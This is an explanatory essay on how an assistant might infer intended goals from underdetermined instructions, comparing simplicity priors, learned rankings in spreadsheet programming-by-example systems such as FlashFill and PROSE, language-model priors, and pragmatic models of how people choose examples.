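# Which prior over intended goals an assistant should use when instructions leave them open

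## Why instructions leave goals open and what a prior adds

A person who gives an instruction almost always wants something more specific than the words say. Whoever or whatever carries out the instruction has to supply the rest, whether that is a new colleague, a kitchen robot, a spreadsheet feature that completes a column from two examples, or a language model that writes code. An *underdetermined instruction* is one that two or more goals fit equally well, even given its examples and context. The *intended goal* is what the person giving the instruction wanted, including what they would confirm if asked. To get from the instruction to the goal, an assistant relies on a *prior*, which is the probability it gives each possible goal before taking the instruction into account. Sometimes a designer has written the prior down, but often it can only be inferred from how the system behaves.

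*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cook who shares a kitchen with a robot. The cook says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and puts water on to boil. Both pasta and a rice dish would fit, but the robot judges pasta more likely and fetches some. When the cook tips the pasta into the pot, the robot rules out a rice dish. Several pasta dishes are still possible with the ingredients in the kitchen, so the robot asks whether the sauce should be red or white. The cook says "red", and the robot fetches a tomato.

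The robot could narrow the possible goals to pasta by checking them against the evidence, but it could not determine which sauce the cook wanted. Red sauce and white sauce were both consistent with everything the cook had said and done. More evidence of the same kind would not help, because actions like salting the water and laying the table are equally likely with either sauce.

### Bayes' rule for goals

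Call each candidate for the intended goal a *hypothesis*. It can take the form of a sentence, a rule, a program or a reward function (a formula that scores outcomes). Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one after the evidence has come in:

P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | goal) × P(goal)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the prior. The factor before it is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed words or actions if that goal were the true one. The left side is the *posterior*. Two goals are easier to compare using odds, because the constant of proportionality cancels. The posterior odds equal the ratio of the likelihoods times the prior odds.

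Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of cooks who want pasta start by boiling water, that 30% of cooks who want a rice dish do, and that the two dinners are equally popular. Seeing a cook boil water then moves the odds from even to 3 to 1 for pasta. Cooks who want red sauce and cooks who want white boil water equally often, so the likelihood ratio between the sauces is 1 and the posterior odds depend only on the prior odds.

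Asking the cook is often the right thing to do, but the decision to ask also depends on a prior. The system that Ghose and colleagues built asks only when it expects the answer to provide enough information to justify interrupting. If red and white are equally probable, the answer provides one bit of information. If the prior gives red a probability of 99 per cent, the expected gain falls to about 0.08 bits, and the robot would probably reach for the tomato without asking.

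### The simplicity prior

Where should the prior come from? The oldest general answer is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. To turn the advice into numbers, fix a language for writing hypotheses and let the *description length* L(h) be the number of bits that hypothesis h takes up in it. A *simplicity prior* halves the probability for each extra bit:

P(h) ∝ 2^(−L(h))

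*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) discusses a programming task that asks for a function returning the maximum value in a mixed list, which may hold whole numbers, decimals and text. "Maximum value" could mean the largest number of any kind or the largest whole number. Both readings give 8 for a list containing 3, 8, 2.5 and the word "pear", so an example built on that list would not show which reading is intended.

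If the first reading takes 12 bits in some language and the second takes 15, their prior weights are 2^(−12) and 2^(−15), so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter reading. With only these two candidates, the shorter reading has a posterior probability of 8/9, or about 89 per cent. Real programs run to hundreds of bits, but the odds depend only on the difference in length.

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently worked out the general theory in the 1960s. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of data is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald contrasts two strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, so almost certainly no program much shorter than the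 string can print it.

*Solomonoff's prior* builds on this. It gives each string the probability that a universal computer (one that can run any program) produces output beginning with that string when the program is chosen by random coin flips. Every program of length ℓ that produces the string contributes 2^(−ℓ), so both shorter programs and more programs increase a string's weight. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, since no procedure finds the shortest program for every string. Practical methods use narrower languages in which the search is feasible.

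### The language decides what counts as short

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who must agree on a code before they communicate. For the mixed list, Python and Scheme disagree about which reading is shorter. In Python, the test for a whole number, `isinstance(x, int)`, is shorter than the test for a number of either kind, `isinstance(x, (int, float))`. In Scheme, an older teaching and research language, the test for a number of either kind, `number?`, is shorter than the test for a whole number, `exact-integer?`. The benchmark's tests show that its developer wanted the largest whole number. A rule that chose the shorter reading would therefore have found the intended goal in Python and missed it in Scheme.

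The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that the shortest programs for any string differ in length by at most c, because a fixed-length interpreter for B, written in A, can run B's programs unchanged. The constant does not grow with the data, so it hardly matters when the data is long.

The choice of language matters a great deal when there are only a handful of goals a few bits apart. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build a general-purpose language in which a chosen string has a very short program. The same method works for the 12-bit reading, "largest number", and the 15-bit reading, "largest whole number". Suppose language B treats the one-bit program 0 as "return the largest whole number", and runs any program that starts with 1 by dropping the 1 and running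 the rest in the old language. B can still express everything the old language could, with at most one extra bit. But "largest whole number" now takes 1 bit and "largest number" takes 13. Program lengths in the two languages never differ by more than 14 bits, yet the odds have changed from 8 to 1 in favour of "largest number" to 4,096 to 1 in favour of "largest whole number".

Even if we exclude B as contrived, sensible languages may still differ by far more than three bits. Kolmogorov, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), estimated that reasonable choices would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That is small compared with the text of *War and Peace*, his example, but not compared with a gap of three bits. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to rule out contrived computers on principle by giving less weight to those that are hard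 for other computers to emulate. The method fails for the set of all computers because the probabilities it needs do not exist, and Müller suspects that every other attempt to remove the constants must fail too. Restricting the class of computers helps somewhat, but someone then has to choose the class.

Defenders have a better argument, that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) grants that for short sequences one can always choose a machine that predicts whatever continuation one likes, but holds that the problem fades as the sequence grows. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, accepts the convergence result for the ideal prior but points out that the computable approximations, the only versions anyone could run, do not always converge. Instructions pose a more basic difficulty, because a sentence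 and two examples make only a short sequence. More data would also separate two goals only where the goals disagree. One list with 9.5 at the top, given with the right answer, would settle the question about the mixed list, but a thousand lists of whole numbers would not.

The *Treatise* also suggests lengthening short sequences by putting everything already known in front of the new data. This seems right. If the prefix includes records of what people turned out to want on earlier occasions, the ranking of goals then comes mostly from those records. This is close to using a *learned prior*, which is fitted to such records directly.

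### Every prior is a simplicity prior in some language

For any prior P, chosen for any reason, there is a code that gives each hypothesis h a length of −log₂ P(h) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Conversely, any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another defines a prior that gives h probability 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the length of its codeword, though these probabilities may sum to less than 1. Grünwald calls this correspondence the most important observation of the tutorial, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) relies on it to interpret a complexity measure on predictors as a prior.

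Suppose a designer has a hunch that people who ask for a maximum usually want whole numbers, and gives that reading probability 1/2 and "largest number" 1/8. The matching code gives them lengths of 1 bit and 3 bits. The designer's favourite is then the simplest hypothesis, although brevity played no part in the choice. Even a prior with no preferences has a matching code, in which four equally probable goals get two bits each. "Prefer the simplest" therefore rules out very little until someone who does not yet know the answer fixes the language. Grünwald notes that once the data are known, one can always design a code that writes them as a single 1.

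In a discussion of which goals training might give an AI system, Carlsmith uses "trivial simplicity" for the mistake of calling a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability. In a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" starts at about 50 per cent and needs one bit of evidence, while "a man with brown hair and a dog" starts much lower and needs more. The first hypothesis is simpler only in the sense that it was more likely to begin with. Occam's razor makes the substantive claim that hypotheses which are simpler by a measure independent of their probability are more probable.

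Carlsmith adds that "shorter programs get more probability" is itself partly empty. Probabilities over infinitely many programs must sum to at most one, so any prior must make very long programs improbable. This requirement doesn't determine how a prior ranks the first ten candidates, or even the first million. A substantive claim for an assistant would be that people's goals are usually the ones that are short in a particular language, chosen in advance. One can check that claim against cases, and it could easily hold for date formats but not for dinner choices.

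### Priors that nobody wrote down

Some inference procedures have an *explicit* prior, which a designer supplies as probabilities or as a scoring rule that ranks candidate programs, perhaps with weights learned from past tasks. A procedure that infers what people value from their behaviour needs a further assumption about the planner, the process, errors included, that turns their goals into behaviour. Anyone with access to an explicit prior can read and change it. A trained neural network has an *implicit* prior in its *inductive bias*, the tendency to arrive at one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. This tendency is not written anywhere in its code.

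One can measure the bias directly in very small networks, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Their networks map seven yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output, which gives 128 possible input combinations and 2^128 possible functions. They set a network's parameters at random a hundred million times and counted how often each function came up. A function's frequency estimates its probability under the network's prior. That probability roughly halved with each extra bit of the function's complexity, as estimated with a standard compression method.

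They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit 64 examples perfectly, so each has a likelihood of 1 and only the prior can distinguish them. A learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on the remaining inputs. Ordinary networks did well when the target function was simple. When the researchers weakened the bias toward simple functions by starting from more widely scattered parameters, the networks still fitted every example but learned functions more complicated than the target and made more mistakes on the remaining inputs. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. The bias helped because the targets were simple by the same measure. The experiment provides no evidence about whether people's goals are also simple by that measure.

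We can't directly survey a large language model's assumptions about what people want, but giving it the same underdetermined request many times is a rough substitute. Richter and Papadakis did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, using beginner-level Python tasks whose descriptions had been deliberately rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They drew ten programs per task and compared what the programs did. All ten behaved identically on 50 to 73 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of rewriting. A model that chose between two readings at odds of 8 to 1 would choose the same reading all ten times only about 31 per cent of the time, so the implicit odds must have been steeper on many of these tasks.

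The ten programs agreed with each other but failed the benchmark's tests on 23 to 55 per cent of the rewritten tasks, compared with roughly a tenth of tasks with the original wording. One example is the mixed list, whose original wording was already ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, but the tests required the largest whole number. Its guess seems reasonable, and many human programmers would make it. But ten identical answers look just like ten answers to a clear question, so the user can't tell from them that the model had to guess.

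Implicit priors can also change without notice when a model is updated. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as advising travellers, and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models still met an omitted requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. That share was 70.7 per cent for format requirements but 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. When the prompt did not ask for skimmable output, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely to produce it than the May version, so developers who relied on that default could lose it without changing their prompts.

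When an assistant has to guess at a goal, it helps to know which prior it used, where that prior came from, what evidence it had, and how far the evidence narrowed the possible goals. We can then test Occam's razor by checking whether the shortest remaining hypothesis, in the language the system actually used, was the goal the person intended. If it wasn't, we can look at what did better, and whether it did so by improving the prior or by getting evidence that distinguished between the goals.

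## Spreadsheet examples and the shortest program

Excel can complete a column from an example. If a user types "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger" at the top of a list of first names, a feature called FlashFill finds a small program that turns one into the other and runs it on the remaining names. Computer scientists call this *programming by example*. It is a good way to test Occam's razor, because the hypotheses are programs in a language that the designers fully specified. We can compare the programs' lengths and check the rest of the column to see whether the chosen one did what the user wanted.

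Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, explains that the idea came from online help forums, where users described what they wanted by giving an expert an example or two. One user wanted to extract the phone numbers from entries such as "John DOE 3 Data [TS]865-000-0000". The expert's first program took the twelve characters after the closing bracket, and it failed on a row without a bracket. The second took three characters to the left of the first hyphen and eight to the right, and it failed on a row with a hyphenated name. The third matched groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens, and the user was satisfied. The user wanted a correct column, and a program that accepted only digits, or only numbers beginning with 865, would have filled it in the same way.

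### Ten million programs from one example

FlashFill's language has only a few operations, which let a program write constant text, copy part of the input, repeat a step, join pieces together and treat different kinds of row differently. The program finds the start and end of the text to copy by counting characters or by describing what is on either side of each position, such as "just before the first number". Gulwani kept the language small so that the search would take a fraction of a second, but noted that a richer language sometimes fits the same data with a simpler program.

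Given an example, FlashFill finds every program in its language that fits it. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) works through an example with the input "Roger" and the output "Mr. Roger". The "M" has to be constant text, because "Roger" contains no M. The "r" after it could also be constant, or it could be the first letter of the name in lower case, or the last letter. The language has more than a thousand expressions that copy an "r" from the input and more than ten thousand that copy "Roger", which makes over 10^7 programs. FlashFill stores the lists of expressions separately instead of storing every combination, so the set takes up little memory. When the user adds a second example, FlashFill keeps the programs that fit both.

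If we ignore why the user chose to fill in that row, only the prior can distinguish between these programs. FlashFill's prior is a ranking, and the top-ranked program fills the column.

Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012) write in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* that Occam's razor inspired the first ranking. It ranked programs higher when they joined fewer pieces, when they used simpler character types, such as letters rather than letters and digits, and when they defined positions by a pattern rather than by counting characters. The preference for patterns has more to do with generality than with length, so even this ranking was not purely a count of symbols.

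### Where simple programs go wrong

Ellis and Gulwani (2017), in *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, describe a user who wants the years from a list of references and fills in the first row. At least five rules fit that row, and they produce different columns:

| Rule | "Missing page numbers, 1993" | "64-67, 1995" | "1992 (1-27)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first number | 1993 | 64 | 1992 |
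| Copy the last number | 1993 | 1995 | 27 |
| Copy the first number after a comma | 1993 | 1995 | nothing |
| Always write "1993" | 1993 | 1993 | 1993 |
| Copy the year | 1993 | 1995 | 1992 |

Copying the first number takes a shorter program than copying the year. A system that always chose the shorter program would put 64 in the second row.

The same thing happened with a column of product codes. The first code, "[CPT-00350", lacked its closing bracket, and the user retyped it with the bracket added. FlashFill had by then led to PROSE, a wider Microsoft library whose developers had tuned its ranking by hand. PROSE chose the simple program, which adds a bracket to the end of every code. A code further down already had its bracket, so it ended up with two. The intended program, which adds a bracket only where one is missing, is longer.

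A third column contained professors' names, and the user wanted "Dr." in front of each. After the user typed "Dr. Rebecca" next to "Rebecca", PROSE filled in the row for "Oliver" with "Do. Oliver". Its program wrote a "D", the first letter of the name in lower case, a full stop, a space and then the whole name, which matched the example only because "Rebecca" begins with an R.

This program joins four pieces, while the intended program joins two, the text "Dr. " and the name. Two preferences in the ranking combined to put the four-piece program on top. One was a preference against constant text, which Ellis and Gulwani relate to the preference for short descriptions, and the other was a preference for copying the beginning of the input, which the developers had added because users very often want that. Copying the "r" reduced the constant text and used the beginning of the input. Each preference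 is reasonable on its own. If we count pieces, the intended program was the simplest, so this case is evidence against PROSE's particular measure more than against simplicity in general.

### Learning the ranking from past tasks

Such preferences are hard to adjust by hand because different tasks require opposite preferences. In "Mr. Roger", the single letter "r" should be constant text. In another of Singh and Gulwani's examples, a user types "M.Sipser" next to "Mark Sipser", and the single letter "M" should come from the input, so that Louis Johnson becomes "L.Johnson". A rule that treated all short fragments as constant text would get the first example right and the second wrong.

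Singh and Gulwani therefore had a computer learn the ranking from past tasks. Each task came with five examples. They counted a program as correct if it fitted all five and incorrect if it fitted one but not the rest, so nobody had to write the right program by hand. The ranking gives each program p a score f(p), a weighted sum of features such as the length of a copied fragment compared with the whole output, whether the text on either side of the fragment is constant, and how common the pattern used to find it is. Some features depend on the example as well as the program, so the ranking is not strictly a prior, but it serves the same purpose.

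To choose the weights, they minimised a loss function that adds up one term for each training example:

Loss = Σ sign(highest f among incorrect programs − highest f among correct programs)

A term is +1 if an incorrect program has the highest score and −1 if a correct one does. Suppose, with invented scores, that two correct programs score 9 and 2 and three incorrect ones score 8, 7 and 5. The term is the sign of 8 − 9, which is −1, the best value. The correct program that scored 2 does no harm by coming last, because FlashFill runs only the top program. If the loss required every correct program to outscore every incorrect one, training would also have to raise that program above the incorrect ones, which might make the result wrong on another task.

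The sign function jumps from −1 to +1, so it doesn't show which small change in the weights would help. Singh and Gulwani replaced it, and the two maximums, with smooth approximations. They could then improve the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them slightly to lower the loss. They restarted it a thousand times from random weights, because a single run can get stuck at a poor solution.

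They tested the ranking on 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums. The baseline was the earlier ranking, which chose the smallest and simplest program. When they trained on 30 per cent of the tasks and tested on the rest, the baseline needed an average of 4.17 examples to learn a task and the learned ranking needed 1.49. In one split, with 123 test tasks, the learned ranking got 91 right from a single example and the baseline got none. With up to two examples, the figures were 110 and 18. The baseline needed all five available examples for 72 tasks, so its average might have been higher if the tasks had included more.

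Both rankings chose from the same programs in the same language, so the difference in results came entirely from how they ordered those programs. About fifty training tasks were enough to produce it. However, the training and test tasks came from the same sources, so the experiment shows that records of what some Excel users wanted can help predict what other Excel users want, but provides less evidence about people with different habits. The improvement mattered commercially because Microsoft had refused to ship FlashFill until it could learn common tasks from one example. Singh and Gulwani say the learned ranking played a pivotal role in making FlashFill usable for millions of people.

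### Looking at what a program produces

Ellis and Gulwani used past tasks to fit a prior over the structure of programs, with features such as which operations a program contained, but the model still produced "Do. Oliver". Nothing in the program's text showed clearly that the output should be "Dr. Oliver".

They found a better clue in the *execution trace*, the record of what a program does as it runs. The faulty program copied the R of "Rebecca" to make "Dr." and then copied it again as part of the name. People seldom want a program to use overlapping parts of the input, so a penalty for this was enough to lower the faulty program's rank. Ellis and Gulwani also used two other trace features. Copying the same part twice was weaker evidence of a mistake, and copying adjacent parts was weak evidence that the program was right.

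Before choosing a program, their system also runs each candidate on the whole column, including the rows that the user has not filled in. It then looks for a few patterns that describe the outputs, using about thirty built-in types such as digits, names and English words. With the intended program for the product codes, one pattern covers every output: an opening bracket, "CPT-", some digits and a closing bracket. The program that always adds a bracket doubles the bracket in one output, which then doesn't fit the pattern. The system scores a program higher if its outputs need few patterns and if the user's own example is a typical instance of one of them.

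Ellis and Gulwani tested these ideas on 447 FlashFill-style tasks, with added operations for dates and numbers, and on 488 tasks of extracting tables from log files. The table shows the share of tasks in which every output was correct. The figures for learned rankings come from tasks not used in training.

| How the program was chosen | String transformation | Text extraction |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the candidates | 13.7% | 14.7% |
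| Learned from execution traces | 46.1% | not used |
| Learned from program structure | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| Learned from outputs | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| Learned from all of these | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| PROSE's hand-tuned ranking | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The combined ranking beat PROSE, even though PROSE's developers had tuned it on these same tasks. In text extraction, ranking by outputs alone did about as well as the combined ranking. Rankings based on structure overfitted badly. Their accuracy on string transformation fell from 77.9 per cent on the training tasks to 57.9 per cent on new ones, while the accuracy of rankings based on outputs fell by less than two points.

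Simplicity still played a part in these results. The candidates were the thousand programs that scored highest on a hand-written measure favouring short and simple ones, and the researchers added examples to a task until at least one candidate was correct. One example was enough for 91 per cent of the string tasks and all of the text extraction tasks. A preference for simple programs was therefore good at getting the intended program onto a shortlist, but much worse at picking it out.

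One reason a program's outputs are more informative than its text is that the programs still in contention all agree on the user's example. They can differ only on the other rows, and the text of a program contains no information about those rows. Suppose a user types "1993" next to "Missing page numbers, 1993". The user probably wants the year if the next rows are references, but the number if they are "Missing page numbers, 12" and "Missing page numbers, 407". A ranking based only on the example and the text of the programs has to make the same choice in both cases, so it will get one of them wrong.

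A program's outputs, unlike its length, also stay the same when someone rewrites it in another language, and they are closer to what the user has in mind. Someone who can't program has no opinion about whether a program should join two pieces or four, but can see at once that "Do. Oliver" is wrong. Gulwani and colleagues had already suggested in 2012 that a ranking could mark down programs whose outputs looked different from the examples.

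This approach has its own bias, because people sometimes want irregular columns. In one of Gulwani's tasks from a help forum, the user wanted to combine a name and a job title as "Alex(Asst.)" and leave the cell empty if either was missing. Ellis and Gulwani's system treats empty outputs as a sign that a program has failed, so it would penalize the intended program here.

### Can simplicity be defended?

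The experiments tested particular measures of simplicity in particular languages, so a defender of Occam's razor can reasonably blame the language. If the language had a single operation for "year", copying the year would take no more code than copying the first number. *FlashFill++* (Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with months. Given the example "nov" and "November", a system that has no date operations may turn "jan" into "Janember". To get every month right, it would need something like a list of all twelve names. An operation that reads a month and writes it out in full would make the intended program very short.

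FlashFill++ has such operations among its more than 40, while FlashFill had three that worked directly on text. But a larger language also contains more unintended programs, which makes ranking harder. Cambronero and colleagues therefore let the designer order operations by precedence, so that the search tries some only after others have failed. They decided what the system needed after interviewing product managers, talking to users and reading help posts. The intended program may well be short in a language built this way, but largely because the designers already knew what people ask for. They could have put the same knowledge into the ranking, since any prior can be written as a set of code lengths.

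Another defence, which has some merit, is that Ellis and Gulwani's output features are themselves a kind of simplicity prior that favours columns with a short description. But the system learned from past tasks how much weight to give each feature, and it relied on built-in knowledge of names, places and dates. Favouring simple columns helped because the language for describing them had terms for the things people put in columns.

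The best theoretical argument for simplicity comes from *Occam learning*, a part of learning theory that Blumer and colleagues developed in the 1980s. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that it passes N randomly drawn tests is less than (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). There are at most 2^L programs of L bits, so the chance that any bad program of that length passes all the tests is less than 2^L × e^(−εN). If we want this chance to be no more than δ, we can solve for ε:

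error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, give a version that works for any prior, with ln(1/P(h)) in place of L ln 2. For a 30-bit program and 95 per cent confidence, the numerator is about 23.8, so it takes about 238 random examples to guarantee an error rate below 10 per cent. With one example, the formula gives an upper bound of about 2,380 per cent, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

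*Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2021) presents PolyGen, a system built on this theory. Finding the smallest program can take too long, so PolyGen looks for one that is small enough. With high probability, the program's size is at most a polynomial function of the intended program's size, and grows more slowly than the number of examples. The second condition rules out programs that store each example in a separate "if" clause. In tests on integer arithmetic with nested conditions, PolyGen generalised almost as well as a system that always returned the smallest program, and it solved far more problems.

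CVC4, which had no preference for small programs, was given 300 random examples of a function that returns the largest of three numbers, and its program was still wrong on more than 97 per cent of inputs. PolyGen, which does prefer small programs, needed about 12 examples on average to get the function exactly right. Simplicity is clearly valuable when the target is a compact algorithm and examples are easy to get.

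Spreadsheet users provide one or two examples, usually from the top of the column, so the guarantee doesn't help them much. Even several examples may leave the same ambiguity. Kumar, Guttula and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems*, gave PROSE three codes, "ABCD_12", "BDJ_535" and "GE_443", each with the part after the underscore as the output. PROSE produced a program that extracted the number at the end, so it turned "B_DS2345" into "2345" when the user wanted "DS2345". More codes of the same form would not have helped, but changing the third one to "GE_D443", with the output "D443", would have ruled out the wrong program.

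### Language models as the prior

Language models can write programs in Python, so they don't need a small special-purpose language, and they have their own prior. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, fine-tuned a model on programs paired with examples of their inputs and outputs. It solved 82 per cent of a difficult set of text-editing tasks, compared with 33 per cent for FlashFill in Excel for Mac. Program length poorly predicted how much computation the model needed to find a program. The model's candidates included a correct program on 88 per cent of the tasks, so on about 6 per cent it generated a correct program but returned a wrong one that also fitted the examples.

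Language models can still generalise from accidental patterns. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) gave GPT-4o one example of a rearranged table and asked it to rearrange others. It scored 79.7 per cent in a single attempt, against 57.1 per cent for Foofah, an older search-based system, and 47.3 per cent for PROSE. In one failure, the user wanted the program to ignore the second column, which happened to contain the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the example. GPT-4o's program used those numbers as positions in a list, and it crashed on a new table where the column contained 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9.

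Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, used the rest of the column, as Ellis and Gulwani had, but with a language model to judge the outputs. Their system, SYNTRA, has one model write a set of candidate programs, discards those that don't fit the example and runs the others on the remaining rows. It then chooses the row where the programs' disagreement will eliminate the most candidates in the worst case. A second model picks the most plausible of the possible outputs for that row. SYNTRA drops every program that gives a different output, and repeats the process until the remaining programs agree on every row.

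They tested SYNTRA on text tasks with one example and four rows to fill in. Choosing at random among the programs that fitted the example got every row right on 73 to 78 per cent of tasks, depending on how the model generated the programs. SYNTRA got every row right on 82 to 84 per cent. Showing the model the other rows before it wrote its programs worked about as well, but this becomes impractical with long columns.

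On the 119 tasks that had both right and wrong candidates, Lee and colleagues were right 37.6 per cent of the time when they picked at random from the different sets of outputs. Picking a program at random raised this to 66.6 per cent. That improvement comes from the model's prior, because the model tended to write more programs that gave the right outputs than programs that gave any particular wrong ones. Judging the outputs row by row raised the figure to 93.3 per cent and took little more than one extra question to a model per task.

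A language model's prior can also be too confident. Chan and Cotterell used six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest systems of 2026, to infer Python functions, starting from a single example. Their method groups together programs that behave alike on a sample of inputs. If no group has more than half the probability, it requests the correct output for the input expected to be most informative. It ended up with the right function in 17 to 33 per cent of cases, after an average of 6 to 16 examples. For five of the six models, this was better than letting the model choose what to ask.

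With all six models, the most probable group was the right one much less often than its probability implied. This is particularly damaging for a system that can ask questions, because if the model initially gives 60 per cent of the probability to a wrong group, the method returns a program from that group without asking anything. Chan and Cotterell prove that, with exact probabilities, the method returns a wrong program only if some wrong group had a higher prior probability than the right one and fitted every answer the method received. They add that the functions came from programming benchmarks and may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the same priors might be better calibrated for real users.

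## Examples chosen to inform the listener

A spreadsheet user who fills in one row as an example has chosen that row from the whole column. That choice may be evidence about what the user wants, but FlashFill's ranking doesn't use it. Several researchers have therefore tried keeping the prior flat, so that every hypothesis starts out equally probable, and modelling how people choose their examples. Two hypotheses that both fit an example can then differ in likelihood.

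### The size principle

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes a number game that shows how examples can inform a listener. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees a few accepted numbers, drawn at random, and judges which others the program would accept.

If a hypothesis h covers |h| numbers, each of them has a 1/|h| chance of coming up. For n independent draws, the likelihood is

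P(examples | h) = 1/|h|^n

provided that h covers every example, and zero otherwise. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*. It favours narrow hypotheses, and each new example strengthens the preference.

Suppose the examples are 2, 8, 16 and 64. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two, not counting 1. The likelihood of these examples is 1/50^4, or one in 6,250,000, under "even numbers" and 1/6^4, or one in 1,296, under "powers of two". This favours "powers of two" by about 4,800 to 1, because four even numbers picked at random are very unlikely to all be powers of two.

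The narrower concept can win even if its description is longer. If "even numbers" takes 10 bits in some language and "powers of two" takes 15, a simplicity prior favours "even numbers" by 32 to 1. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of "powers of two" by 50/6, which is worth about three bits. After one example, "even numbers" is still ahead by nearly 4 to 1. After two, "powers of two" leads by about 2 to 1, and after four by about 150 to 1.

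The player still needs a prior. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" covers only the four examples, so its likelihood is five times that of "powers of two". A simplicity prior corrects for this, because naming the exceptions would surely take more than the two or three bits needed to cancel the advantage. Tenenbaum left such rules out of the model. Nearly all of the model's 5,083 hypotheses are ranges of consecutive numbers, but half the prior probability goes to a few dozen mathematical properties, so the prior is far from flat.

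Eight people played the game. When they had seen only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated almost every number near 0 or 1, depending on whether it was a power of two. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they favoured nearby numbers. The model's predictions matched these ratings closely, with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Without the size principle, R² fell to 0.74. It was 0.47 for a version that always chose the smallest hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them.

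*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found that language models playing the game relied more on mathematical rules than people did and needed more examples to generalise. *CogGym* (2026) presents a case chosen because models and people disagreed sharply. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only two of eleven people thought 41 was likely to be next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted it in all ten runs, on the grounds that the numbers were all odd. The size principle gives some support to the people's judgement. The game has 50 odd numbers but only 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so three examples favour the range by 8 to 1 before the prior is taken into account.

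### Why this example and not another

Tenenbaum's examples came up at random, but someone who is trying to explain a concept picks them on purpose. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compare {2, 2, 2} with {2, 18, 202} as examples of even numbers. Random draws would produce either set equally often, yet only {2, 18, 202} would be much use to a learner. In their formula, a teacher chooses data d to teach a concept h with probability

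P(d | h) ∝ P(learner infers h | d)^α

When α is 0, the teacher picks data at random. As α grows, the teacher becomes more likely to pick the most helpful data.

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the *rational speech acts* framework in 2012. It models mathematically how a listener uses *pragmatic inference*, interpreting a message by asking why the speaker chose it over the alternatives. Suppose a user wants a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes a set of strings. The user has one of three patterns in mind and can type one of three strings as an example.

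The calculation starts with a *literal listener*, which gives equal probability to every pattern that fits the example:

| Example | 0s only, `0+` | 0s, then any 1s, `0+1*` | Any string, `[01]*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An *informative speaker* chooses each example in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then pick the right pattern. To get these figures, divide each column by its total:

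| Example | 0s only | 0s, then any 1s | Any string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

A *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the user is an informative speaker. With a flat prior, this means dividing each row by its total:

| Example | 0s only | 0s, then any 1s | Any string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
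| 01 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the user types 01 as an example, the pragmatic listener prefers `0+1*` (one or more 0s, then any number of 1s) to `[01]*` (any string of 0s and 1s), because someone who wanted to match any string would more likely have typed 10. A rule that chose the pattern with the fewest parts would wrongly pick `[01]*`, which has one part, over `0+1*`, which has two.

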